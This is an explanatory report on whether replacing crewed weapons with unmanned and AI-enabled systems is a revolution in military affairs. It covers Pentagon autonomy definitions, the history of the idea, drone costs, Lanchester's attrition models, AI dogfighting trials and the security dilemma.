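# Military Competition and the Replacement of Crewed Weapons by Unmanned and AI-Enabled Ones

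## What does it mean to call unmanned weapons a revolution in military affairs?

Unmanned weapons are armed vehicles with nobody aboard. They operate in the air, on land, and on or under water, steered remotely by a person or by their own software. For a long time armed forces treated them mostly as support for crewed platforms, such as fighter jets, tanks and frigates. States now move money and missions from crewed platforms to unmanned ones and let them do more without instructions, partly out of fear that a rival will do it first. In October 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command with a branch in each of the armed services, as Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Two months later, officials had deadlines for setting it up, according to Vincent (2026) in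 *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Many strategists call the shift to unmanned weapons a revolution in military affairs (RMA), meaning that technology, doctrine and organisation change together and make older ways of fighting ineffective. Others see it as a large but ordinary change, of the kind armies absorb every generation or so.

The argument for the stronger view is that unmanned systems give a force an advantage over one that lacks them, so rival governments must acquire them without delay. On this view, crewed forces will give way to unmanned ones, and states will resist any agreement that limits how much autonomy they may build into a weapon.

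Each step needs its own support, because each can fail even when the one before it holds. For example, the US Navy fielded automatic ship-defence guns in the 1980s, and these can detect and shoot at an incoming threat faster than any human, as Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026). Dozens of militaries now use some kind of autonomous missile defence, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The advantage was real and other states wanted it too, but the guns protect ships' crews and did not replace them.

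### Taking out the crew and taking out the decision

The guns also show why the usual vocabulary is confusing. People use "drone", "robot" and "autonomous weapon" almost interchangeably, which blurs the difference between removing the crew from the vehicle and removing the human from the decision to fire. A military can do either without the other.

The current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes remote operation from autonomy. It covers armed platforms whether the operator is on board or elsewhere, and defines a "remotely operated platform" as one whose operator actively controls it without being physically on it. The term describes where the operator is, not who or what selects the target.

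The Pentagon has three further terms that distinguish weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. An autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets" with no more input from its operator once someone has switched it on. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let a person step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has already selected.

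Semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks nothing, because nobody has chosen a target for it, while an operator-supervised weapon fires once someone has switched it on. Academics usually describe this as the difference between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches those phrases roughly to the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. A stop button therefore does not make a weapon semi-autonomous, though many people assume in public debate that it does.

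These wordings date from January 2023, and in 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review them. They had changed little since the original of November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the original referred to a "human operator", while the later text has just "operator". The policy sets requirements that a weapon must meet rather than banning weapons. Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office during the 2023 update, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

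Four familiar systems show how a weapon can rank differently on the two scales. The Reaper is a large American drone used heavily over Afghanistan. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is small and cheap, and its pilot steers it by live video from its camera, usually into the target. Some FPV drones have terminal guidance, which is software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight without the pilot.

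| System | Is anyone aboard? | Who selects the target? | Where it falls in the Pentagon's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed fighter jet | Yes, the pilot | The pilot | Crewed platform; the "fire and forget" missiles it carries normally count as semi-autonomous |
| Remotely piloted Reaper | No | A crew on the ground, over a data link | Remotely operated platform |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | No | The pilot, before the software takes over | Semi-autonomous |
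| Automatic ship-defence gun | Yes, the ship's company | The gun's own sensors and software, once sailors switch it on | Operator-supervised autonomous |

The most autonomous of the four weapons, the gun that defends a crewed ship, is also the one with the most people around it. The Pentagon requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised guns that protect crewed ships from sudden or massed attacks and fire at missiles and other equipment, not people. The Reaper, by contrast, has no crew aboard, but humans make every decision to fire.

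FPV drones come closest to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators still chose the final target groups on their screens. But according to Just Security, each drone could correct its course after losing its radio signal, rank targets with onboard computer vision and detonate by itself. Because a person had selected the targets, the drones appear to be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which requires a human to choose a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not, because the software could then attack any example it found. Just Security finds that the Pentagon's text does not make clear whether a swarm of drones may hunt tanks one by one if they have scattered for cover in the twenty minutes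 since scouts spotted their formation.

A weapon's hardware alone doesn't determine its category either. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop" because it can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in use. By contrast, the Israeli Harpy has been able to find and destroy enemy radars without further human input since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as choosing its own targets. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that the useful question is "How autonomous is it?", and that the answer depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it.

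The distinction matters for the three-step argument because its conclusion combines two claims on different scales. The first is that crews will disappear from vehicles, which concerns where people sit, and the second is that states will refuse limits on autonomy, which concerns who decides to fire. Evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for the other.

### A Soviet idea in a Pentagon office

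The word "revolution" came into this debate from the Soviet Union. Soviet theorists had been discussing a third twentieth-century revolution in military affairs since the mid-1970s, according to *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (Watts, 2011). They expected it to come from precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command. The most prominent of them was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff. *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) reviews his publications from 1977 to 1985 and finds that he consistently forecast such a change.

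Anxiety drove much of this writing, as the Soviets watched a more advanced rival turn new technology into weapons and tried to work out how it would use them. Their forecast centred on what they called the reconnaissance-strike complex, a single network in which sensors find targets, computers pass the data along, and long-range weapons hit the targets. Krepinevich (2002), in *The Military-Technical Revolution*, an assessment he wrote inside the Pentagon ten years before it was published, reports that the Soviets expected two stages. In the first, fast information and accurate long-range fire would raise the value of satellites, unmanned systems and automated attack. The second would bring lasers, particle beams and robotics. Unmanned weapons were therefore part of the theory from early on, but not yet the main part.

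The most attentive reader in Washington was Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon unit that compared American military power with that of rivals. In 2002 Marshall remarked that it had been odd for Americans to lay the groundwork for the revolution while Soviet officers did the theorising. He also recalled that his office had reasoned at the time that if these systems worried the Soviets so much, it would be useful to invest more in them and worry the Soviets further. Military competition was therefore part of the American version of the idea from the beginning.

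The 1991 Gulf War brought the idea to public attention. In December 1990, while American troops were still gathering in the region, Marshall asked his military assistant, Army officer Andrew Krepinevich, to consider how military competition might change as Soviet power waned. They met again in the first days of the air campaign and discussed how they would recognise a new blitzkrieg. Krepinevich's assessment circulated in July 1992 under the Soviet name "military-technical revolution". The name later became "revolution in military affairs", he recalls, because the word "technical" made too many people think only of gadgets.

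Krepinevich called the Gulf War a precursor, while many observers took the quick victory over Iraq as proof that the revolution had already happened. American forces had fought with no dramatically new doctrine and no major new kind of unit, and they had dropped about nine thousand laser-guided bombs, roughly as many as during the 1972 Linebacker air operations in Southeast Asia.

### Krepinevich's four elements

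Krepinevich judged that the Gulf War fell short of a military revolution, and two years later he set out his standard in full in *Cavalry to Computer* (1994). A military revolution, he wrote, happens when armed forces build new technologies into a significant number of their systems and combine them with new ways of operating and new organisations, fundamentally changing the character of conflict. It is marked by a dramatic gain in fighting effectiveness, often tenfold or more. He counted as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century, starting with the English archers and Swiss pikemen who ended the dominance of heavy cavalry.

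A revolution in military affairs requires four elements: technological change, the development of systems from it, operational innovation and organisational adaptation. Technology makes a revolution possible but does not produce one by itself.

Krepinevich's clearest example is the fall of France in 1940. The technology was the internal combustion engine, better aircraft design and the radio, which the great powers had used to build systems, above all tanks and modern warplanes. British and French armoured forces roughly equalled Germany's in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. Germany's advantage came from the operational concept it had developed between the wars, using tanks, aircraft and radio together in fast-moving attacks, and from the panzer division, the organisation it had built to carry this out. France fell in six weeks, a result that an analyst could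 not have predicted by counting tanks.

The battle of Cambrai in November 1917 shows what the same technology achieved without the other elements. The British attacked with nearly five hundred tanks and aircraft overhead, tried to coordinate by wireless, and broke the German line along twelve kilometres within hours. They achieved very little after that because their commanders had not planned for a breakthrough on that scale, the tanks broke down, and the wireless sets lacked range and reliability. In 1994 Krepinevich compared his own time to the early 1920s, after Cambrai but before the creation of the panzer division.

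A large stock of drones would satisfy the first two elements of his test, but it would not by itself show that an army had changed how it fights or organises itself. The fact that drones have been around for decades does not rule out a revolution, since the change from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships took about half a century and the nuclear revolution took about fifteen years. On his account, a change is revolutionary if it is large enough and people recognise fairly suddenly that the old measures of military strength no longer work.

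In his National Interest essay, Krepinevich also saw no lasting monopolies in the last two centuries of military revolutions. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first battleship to carry only big guns, in 1906, and by 1910 Germany had partly offset the lead with ships of its own. The first country to adopt a new weapon leads for only a few years, but that can be decisive, as France discovered. A general staff that reads this history will probably worry less about failing to lead than about being the last to adapt.

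### From guided bombs to robots

Work for the same Pentagon office led to the idea being applied to unmanned weapons. In 1993 a defence analyst, Michael Vickers, drafted a paper for Marshall's staff on what war would look like once a major rival had guided weapons as good as America's. The paper led to a series of war games between 1995 and 2000, set in the year "20XX" so that the players wouldn't waste time arguing about dates. Robert Work and Shawn Brimley, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adapted that label in *20YY* (2014) for the age they expected to follow, which they called the Robotic Age.

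Work and Brimley argued for unmanned weapons on grounds of cost and numbers. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the munitions American forces used in the Gulf War and nearly 65 percent of those they used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For years nobody else could fight that way on any scale, but by 2014 China, Russia and Iran were all acquiring the means, and some armed groups already had them. A crewed ship or aircraft needs stealth, long reach or heavy defences to survive accurate salvos, and these are expensive, so the United States could afford fewer ships and aircraft. The cost of pay and benefits per active-duty service member also rose 57 percent between 2001 and 2012. A shrinking force would face enemies who could hit most of what they aimed at. It would need more ships and aircraft, and Work and Brimley thought the affordable way to get them was to build them without crews.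 Personnel costs would put less pressure on a state that conscripts its soldiers cheaply.

The United States already owned thousands of unmanned systems in 2014, but Work and Brimley called the figure deceptive because commanders mostly used the machines to support crewed ones, often in places where nobody could shoot back. They expected increasingly autonomous machines to take on central roles in every domain, from the seabed to space. Many would be cheap enough that designers could build them "to be lost in combat". A swarm could keep operating after losing some of its members, whereas a single expensive aircraft could be lost to one hit. Humans would stay behind the front, set the mission and authorise lethal attacks, though Work and Brimley expected fewer cases to require a human as the software improved.

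They also expected commercial firms to lead. Governments had paid for stealth and satellites, but companies selling to consumers and businesses were now driving progress in computing, AI and robotics. The technology would therefore spread faster than guided weapons had, which made it more likely that someone would surprise the United States. Small, rich states such as Singapore or Qatar might field forces out of proportion to their populations. They had no doubt that all this would happen, calling it "no longer a matter of if, but only a matter of when".

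Work and Brimley did not call the shift to unmanned weapons a revolution in military affairs because, by their account, the term had picked up two beliefs in the 1990s that they rejected outright: that technology would let commanders see everything on the battlefield, and that future wars would be short and nearly bloodless. They preferred the older term "military-technical revolution" for a leap in effectiveness that comes from new technology, and kept "revolution in warfare" for the wider upheaval that such a leap may or may not cause. They wrote that a military-technical revolution might be coming, but were more tentative about a revolution in warfare.

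Christian Brose, who had run the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was willing to use the name. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in April, Brose (2019) complained that Washington had been announcing this revolution under one label after another since 1992 and failing to deliver it. He argued that the technology was now real.

He predicted that successful militaries would rely on large numbers of small, cheap, expendable and highly autonomous machines. The United States had instead built its military from small numbers of large, expensive, heavily crewed systems that are hard to replace. Such a force, he wrote, would not survive on future battlefields. Cheap sensors would make hiding nearly impossible, so that stealth was "living on borrowed time", and accurate weapons would arrive in greater numbers than a few ships or aircraft could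 withstand. A navy might send dozens of autonomous vessels resembling missile barges where it had once sent one destroyer.

This forecast depended heavily on autonomy. Brose pointed out that even a supposedly unmanned system in 2019 needed dozens of people to fly it, maintain it and sort through its data. Large numbers would become affordable only when software let one person run many machines. A side that could replace its losses more cheaply than the enemy could inflict them would win over time. He allowed for a transition in which aircraft carriers and other older systems kept serving alongside the new ones.

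Brose's essay contains all three steps of the argument. He wrote that militaries that adapt to the new technologies "will dominate those that do not". He also asserted, without offering evidence, that China and Russia were moving ahead with fewer ethical concerns. He concluded that the greater danger was that Americans would trust machines too little and move too slowly. Brose wanted systems to be autonomous only as far as ethics permit, but he thought existing law and practice could settle many of the moral questions, and he did not expect the campaign to ban "killer robots" to stop the change. He expected resistance from pilots and ship drivers who would lose their jobs, companies that earn billions on traditional systems, and members of Congress with factories in their districts. If they prevailed, he warned, the change might come only after the United States had lost a major war, when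 it would probably be too late.

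## What does a force gain by removing the crew, and then the remote operator?

Brose, like Work and Brimley before him, assumed that an uncrewed machine would be cheaper to build than a crewed one and that its loss would be easier to accept. This is plainly true of small drones but much less clear for large ones, partly because they still need many people on the ground. Handing the remote operator's job to software is a separate decision, and militaries have different reasons for it: radio links fail, there are too few operators, and people react slowly.

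### The price of carrying people

A pilot needs a cockpit, an ejection seat, oxygen and cabin pressure, and the airframe and engine have to be larger to carry the weight of this equipment. *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (Lofgren, 2021) notes that the usual explanation for drones' lower cost is their lack of life support. Pilots also get tired, whereas a drone's remote crew can hand over to a fresh crew in mid-flight. The Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* reports that American military drones fly longer sorties than crewed surveillance aircraft and log about twice as many hours a year.

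The human body also limits how hard an aircraft can turn. A trained pilot in a pressure suit can withstand about nine times the force of gravity for a few seconds, and designers build fighters to roughly that limit. An unmanned aircraft could turn harder, but it would need a stronger and heavier airframe, which would reduce the saving from removing the crew. Drones built for long flights, like the Reaper, turn far more gently than fighters.

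The Budget Office compared the costs of the Air Force's RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large unmanned surveillance aircraft, and the Navy's P-8, a crewed patrol aircraft. The Global Hawk cost $239 million on average and the P-8 $307 million, according to the summary on Acquisition Talk, Lofgren's blog. Running the Global Hawk cost about $18,700 per flying hour, 38 percent less than the $29,900 projected for the P-8. But once the Budget Office added the purchase price, the saving per flying hour fell to 17 percent. It could fall that far only if a Global Hawk flies fewer hours over its life than a P-8, so that each hour accounts for a larger share of its purchase price.

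Accidents are one reason to expect drones to have shorter lives than crewed aircraft. Between 1994 and 2019 the Air Force lost Global Hawk drones at a rate of 23 per million flying hours, while the Navy had lost none of its crewed P-8s. The comparison is a bit unfair to the drone, since the P-8 is newer and derived from a proven airliner, and drone accident rates have fallen over time. Still, designers have less reason to pay for backup systems when nobody is aboard, and there is no crew in the cockpit to improvise when something breaks.

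Switching from jets to Reapers also saves little manpower, though it moves people out of danger. A Reaper needs the dozens of people Brose complained about: a pilot and a sensor operator at a ground station, a team near the runway to launch and land it, mechanics, and analysts to watch the video. It also needs a satellite link to connect them.

The clearest gain from removing the crew is that they are no longer in danger. When a drone comes down, no crew member is killed or captured, and no rescue helicopter has to fly into the same air defences. The air force also keeps the crew's experience. A fighter pilot takes years to train, and the training requires its own aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* reports that the US Air Force asked for 23 new T-7A training jets in its 2027 budget. Someone can learn to fly a small FPV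 drone in weeks, but Reaper crews need a good deal longer, so the reduction in training is also largest for the smallest machines.

### From $92 million to $35,000

Prices of unmanned weapons vary too widely for an average to be meaningful. The table compares some American weapons with the F-35A, the Air Force's version of the main American stealth fighter. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an unmanned jet built to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, is a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself when it hits its target.

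| Weapon | Price each | How many for the price of one F-35A |
|---|---|---|
| F-35A crewed fighter | $92 million | 1 |
| MQ-9 Reaper | $30–50 million | 2 or 3 |
| CCA | Under about $30 million | 3 or more |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | Over $2 million | Up to 46 |
| LUCAS | About $35,000 | About 2,600 |

The F-35A figure is an average for the latest production lots and includes the engine and radar. It has risen from $82.5 million in the previous lots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Each F-35 Variant Really Costs Right Now*. The Navy and Marine Corps versions cost more than $110 million each.

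The CCA figure is less certain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the Air Force keeps the exact price secret and says only that it is meeting or beating its goal of a third of the cost of an F-35. A price near $25 million is a plausible guess. The Air Force also buys the software that flies the aircraft under separate contracts, a policy that the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls "software sold separately". The price of the airframe may therefore leave out part of the total cost.

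American forces first used LUCAS, the bargain in the table, in the 2026 war with Iran. It went from public unveiling to combat in seven months, the retired rear admiral Lorin Selby told Aerospace America. Its simplicity also makes it easier to replace. But it carries only about 18 kilograms of explosives, which suits a radar or a fuel depot but would do little to a hardened bunker. A Tomahawk costs nearly sixty times as much, but its warhead weighs several hundred kilograms, so it costs closer to three times as much per kilogram delivered. FPV drones are cheaper than LUCAS but usually carry only a kilogram or two of explosives over several kilometres. Wayne Phelps, a retired Marine officer who has written a book on drone warfare, cautioned that it was too early to judge from public reports how effective LUCAS had been.

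The Reaper, by contrast, costs as much as a serious warplane but can't defend itself like one, since it is slow, easy to see on radar and built for skies where it won't be shot at. By August 2026 the United States had lost at least 45 Reapers worth more than $1.3 billion in the war with Iran, about a quarter of its fleet, three officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It could not easily replace them because, as The Washington Times (2026) reported in June, no Reaper production line was still running.

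Some of those losses occur because commanders can send Reapers into places where they would not risk a pilot, so a high loss rate isn't proof of a bad aircraft. But whether an aircraft is "attritable", meaning that a commander can accept losing it, depends on its price as well as whether it carries a crew. An air force that can't replace a $30 million drone will soon start to protect it much as it protects a fighter. Fontanellaz (2026), in *Why do big drones still matter?*, argues against dismissing large drones, although he agrees that modern air defences are shooting them down in growing numbers. The US Air Force wants to replace the Reaper with swarms of attritable aircraft that launch missiles from long range, according to Aviation Week's *MQ-9 Replacement Opens Door To Futuristic Air War Concept*.

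### Ten jets against thirty drones, or ninety

Suppose a jet is much better than a drone but costs much more. Which should a government buy? In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two simple models of how opposing forces wear each other down, and they give very different answers to this question.

Take J jets and D drones. Each jet destroys drones at a rate *a*, and each drone destroys jets at a rate *b*. If everyone can see and shoot at everyone else, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

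dD/dt = −aJ and dJ/dt = −bD

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aJ² − bD² stays constant throughout the fight. The two sides are evenly matched when aJ² = bD². Under this result, known as Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the quality of its members multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

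If each jet is nine times as effective as a drone, ten jets have a strength of 9 × 10², or 900. Thirty drones are enough to match them, since their strength is 30², which is also 900.

The other model describes two quite different kinds of fight. In one, the combatants meet in a series of duels, so that extra drones have to wait their turn. In the other, both sides fire blindly into an area, so that extra drones give the enemy more to hit. For blind fire, losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters:

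dD/dt = −aJD and dJ/dt = −bJD

This time aJ − bD stays constant, so strength is quality multiplied by the unsquared number. Under this linear law, ten jets have a strength of 90, and it takes ninety drones to match them.

At illustrative prices of $90 million for a jet and $25 million for a drone, the ten jets cost $900 million. Thirty drones cost $750 million, which makes them the better buy, but ninety cost $2.25 billion, two and a half times as much as the jets.

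The result depends heavily on the inputs. At these prices, a jet costs as much as 3.6 drones. Under the linear law, drones are the cheaper way to match a jet only if the jet is less than 3.6 times as effective as a drone. Under the square law, they stay cheaper until the jet is about thirteen times as effective, because 3.6 squared is roughly thirteen. The saving disappears if the drone's price rises to $30 million, because thirty drones then cost as much as the ten jets. The jet's ninefold advantage in effectiveness is also an assumption, and it would change with the mission, the weapons and the enemy.

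Which law applies depends mostly on whether the drones can all fight at the same time. The square law applies only if all of them are within range, know where the jets are, and can switch to a new target when one goes down. If forty drones fight the ten jets under the square law, the drones destroy every jet and about 26 drones survive. With the same machines under the linear law, the jets destroy every drone and five or six jets survive.

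Poor timing can do similar damage. Suppose the square law holds and the thirty drones arrive in three waves of ten. The first wave faces all ten jets and is destroyed after shooting down, on average, less than one of them. By the end of the third wave, all the drones are lost and about eight jets remain. If the thirty drones had arrived together, they would have fought the jets to a draw. Slow drones launched from scattered sites, with jammed radios and no shared picture of the battle, are quite likely to arrive separately.

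Range can matter even more. If the jets can fire from a hundred kilometres and the drones have to come within ten, the drones take losses for most of their approach without being able to fire back, and neither law describes the fight. Limited ammunition, however, favours the drones. Lanchester's models assume that neither side runs out, but ten jets with four missiles each have only forty shots. If three in four hit, the jets destroy thirty drones, and a force of ninety still has sixty left when the missiles are gone.

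The models fit one-way attack drones less well, since each drone is used up in a single attack, whether it hits or misses. Concentration still matters, though, because a defence that can handle five drones a minute can cope with a hundred spread over an hour but not with a hundred at once.

### Why the operator goes next

Jamming is the most immediate reason to give drones more autonomy. A remotely operated drone sends video to its operator and receives commands, both usually by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies and can break the link by drowning out either signal. A drone approaching its target usually moves away from its operator and towards the enemy's transmitter, which makes jamming easier. A drone flying low may also lose the signal behind a hill or a building. The link therefore tends to break in the last stretch of the flight, when the operator needs it most.

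Terminal guidance steers the drone through the final stretch of its flight, once the operator has picked the target. Jammers can also block satellite navigation, so a drone may need software that navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images.

Other remedies for jamming keep the operator in charge. Some drones unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them, which no radio jammer can affect, though the cable adds weight and can snag. Some LUCAS drones carry terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service, which Selby said allowed them to cooperate and change targets "while keeping humans in the loop". Jamming is a good argument for letting a drone finish an attack its operator has begun, but a weaker one for letting it choose whom to attack, because a military could also program a drone that loses contact to turn back or crash harmlessly. However, a jammer would then defeat the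 drone every time.

The second pressure is a shortage of people. If each drone needs its own pilot, a force can use only as many at a time as it has pilots on duty. To give a sense of the scale, in 2026 the Pentagon delivered more than 25,000 systems, including both autonomous systems and equipment for shooting drones down, to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026). *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) found that militaries expected autonomy to lower operating costs mainly by using manpower more efficiently.

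Automating the flying solves most of this. One person can give a group of drones a destination and let the software handle the steering, spacing and fuel. CCAs are meant to work like this, with a fighter pilot giving them occasional instructions. Approving attacks is harder when many drones reach their targets together. Suppose an operator needs thirty seconds to look at a target and approve an attack. That operator can approve twenty attacks in ten minutes, so a thousand drones attacking in that time would need fifty operators. A commander can hire the fifty, spread out the attack, let operators approve groups of targets instead of single ones, or let the software decide. The last two options avoid both the extra operators and the longer attack, but they begin to blur the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

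Removing the operator also lets a weapon respond faster. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to even a simple signal, and much longer to understand a complicated scene. A satellite link can add a second or more. This delay hardly matters for a Reaper circling over a road, but it matters a great deal for a ship under missile attack, which is why ship-defence guns are automatic. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that most weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were defensive, worked under human supervision, and were intended to fire on their own only when people would be too slow.

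Attackers less clearly need the same speed, because they can often choose when to strike and take time to consider the target. The main exception is close air combat, where both sides attack and defend within the same few seconds. The United States has spent years testing AI for this kind of combat.

### From simulated dogfights to real sensors

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn to fight another aircraft at close range. Eight teams had less than a year to prepare. In the final in August 2020, an AI agent from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat the other teams' agents and then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The programme's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the AI had consistently beaten the human "in this limited environment", according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials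 Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up in the trials, an agent built at Lockheed Martin that also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Three lower-level programs each specialised in part of a dogfight, and a higher-level program picked which of the three should fly at any moment.

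The agent could adjust the controls fifty times a second, far faster than a person can react. The simulator also gave it information no pilot has: the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor errors. To score, an agent had to keep its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet, and it did more damage the closer it got. There were no missiles, no second enemy and no doubt about which aircraft was hostile. The trials were good evidence that software could out-fly a person when it had complete information about the fight, but they did not show how well it would do if it had to find the enemy first.

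The next tests used a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for experiments. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that AI agents flew it in dogfights against crewed F-16s in 2023. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in a little over a second, which is about the delay on a satellite link, so nobody could fly such a pass from a distant ground station.

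The X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Kohler does not give a score for the dogfights. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said treating the programme as a dogfighting contest "misses the point". The Air Force wanted to know whether machine learning could safely fly a real aircraft.

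Newer tests have covered some of what the 2020 trials left out. In May and June 2025, the Swedish company Saab flew a Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, against a crewed Gripen D. The aircraft fought beyond visual range, where most modern air combat takes place. Centaur manoeuvred using data from the Gripen's own sensors and told the pilot when to fire simulated weapons, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*.

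In August 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent on the X-62A had carried out 27 intercepts of a live T-38 training jet over eight flights. The agent tracked the T-38 through an infrared sensor and steered the X-62A into position to attack. Tracking a target this way is much harder than being given its exact position, although a single training jet is a fairly easy opponent. Installing the agents on the aircraft and testing them on the ground took three months, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

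AI has also moved beyond the one experimental aircraft. In July 2026 DARPA announced that an AI agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit that left the jet's core software unchanged. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the Air Force has modified six F-16s this way, and that a human pilot handles take-off and can take over at any time. The next step is to test AI in fights beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the programme, told DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it in the confusion of a real war.

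Software has become very good at flying aircraft, and the CCAs have no pilot aboard to take over from it. People still decide whether to fire, however. When Anduril's prototype, the YFQ-44A, fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target in July 2026, the Air Force kept a human in charge of releasing the weapon, according to Air Force Materiel Command.

One reason for caution is that recognising a target is often harder than out-flying it. A jet in an empty sky stands out as a hot object against a cold background, but a tank under trees, next to a burnt-out tank and a tractor, is much harder to identify. Militaries have had automatic target recognition since the 1970s, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that its performance fell off rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, but the software still learns from examples,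 and an enemy has a strong incentive to use decoys, fresh camouflage or captured vehicles to create scenes that the examples did not include. A human operator can make the same mistakes but is more likely to notice that something looks odd and ask.

Software has one great advantage over a pilot because it can be copied. An air force that has trained one good agent can load it into a thousand aircraft overnight, and the US Air Force requires CCA software to follow a common design so that it can move between aircraft types. But the copies share the same faults, so an enemy who finds a trick that fools one drone can use it against all of them until someone fixes the code. A shared fault can also ground every aircraft of a type after one accident. When a General Atomics YFQ-42A prototype crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026, test flights of the type stopped for about six weeks and resumed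 with a software fix.

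## How does rivalry turn that advantage into pressure?

If a government looked only at its own needs, it could buy the small drones that plainly save money and take its time over the rest. But a government with a rival must also consider what happens if the rival moves first. The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for this predicament, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond, even if nobody wants a war.

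Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with ordinary life, where people can usually protect themselves without threatening anyone, for example by putting bars on their windows. States rarely have that option. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a fleet of its own, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought the British were right to see the German navy as a weapon against them, but often forgot how their own fleet looked to Germany.

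Good intentions don't solve the problem, because no authority above states can enforce a promise and a peaceful government can't bind its successors.

### A drone's purpose is hard to see

Jervis argues that how badly states suffer from the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell a force built for attack from one built for defence. If attacking is easier and the forces look alike, a peaceful state has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor and may gain by striking first. Peaceful states can protect themselves without frightening each other when defending is easier and the forces look different, because an aggressor's purchases then reveal its intentions.

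A purely defensive weapon, such as a fort, keeps the enemy out but can't enter the enemy's territory. Mobile weapons are harder to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield, even though such missiles look defensive. Jervis still considered short-range weapons more useful to a defender, since they can't reach far into enemy land.

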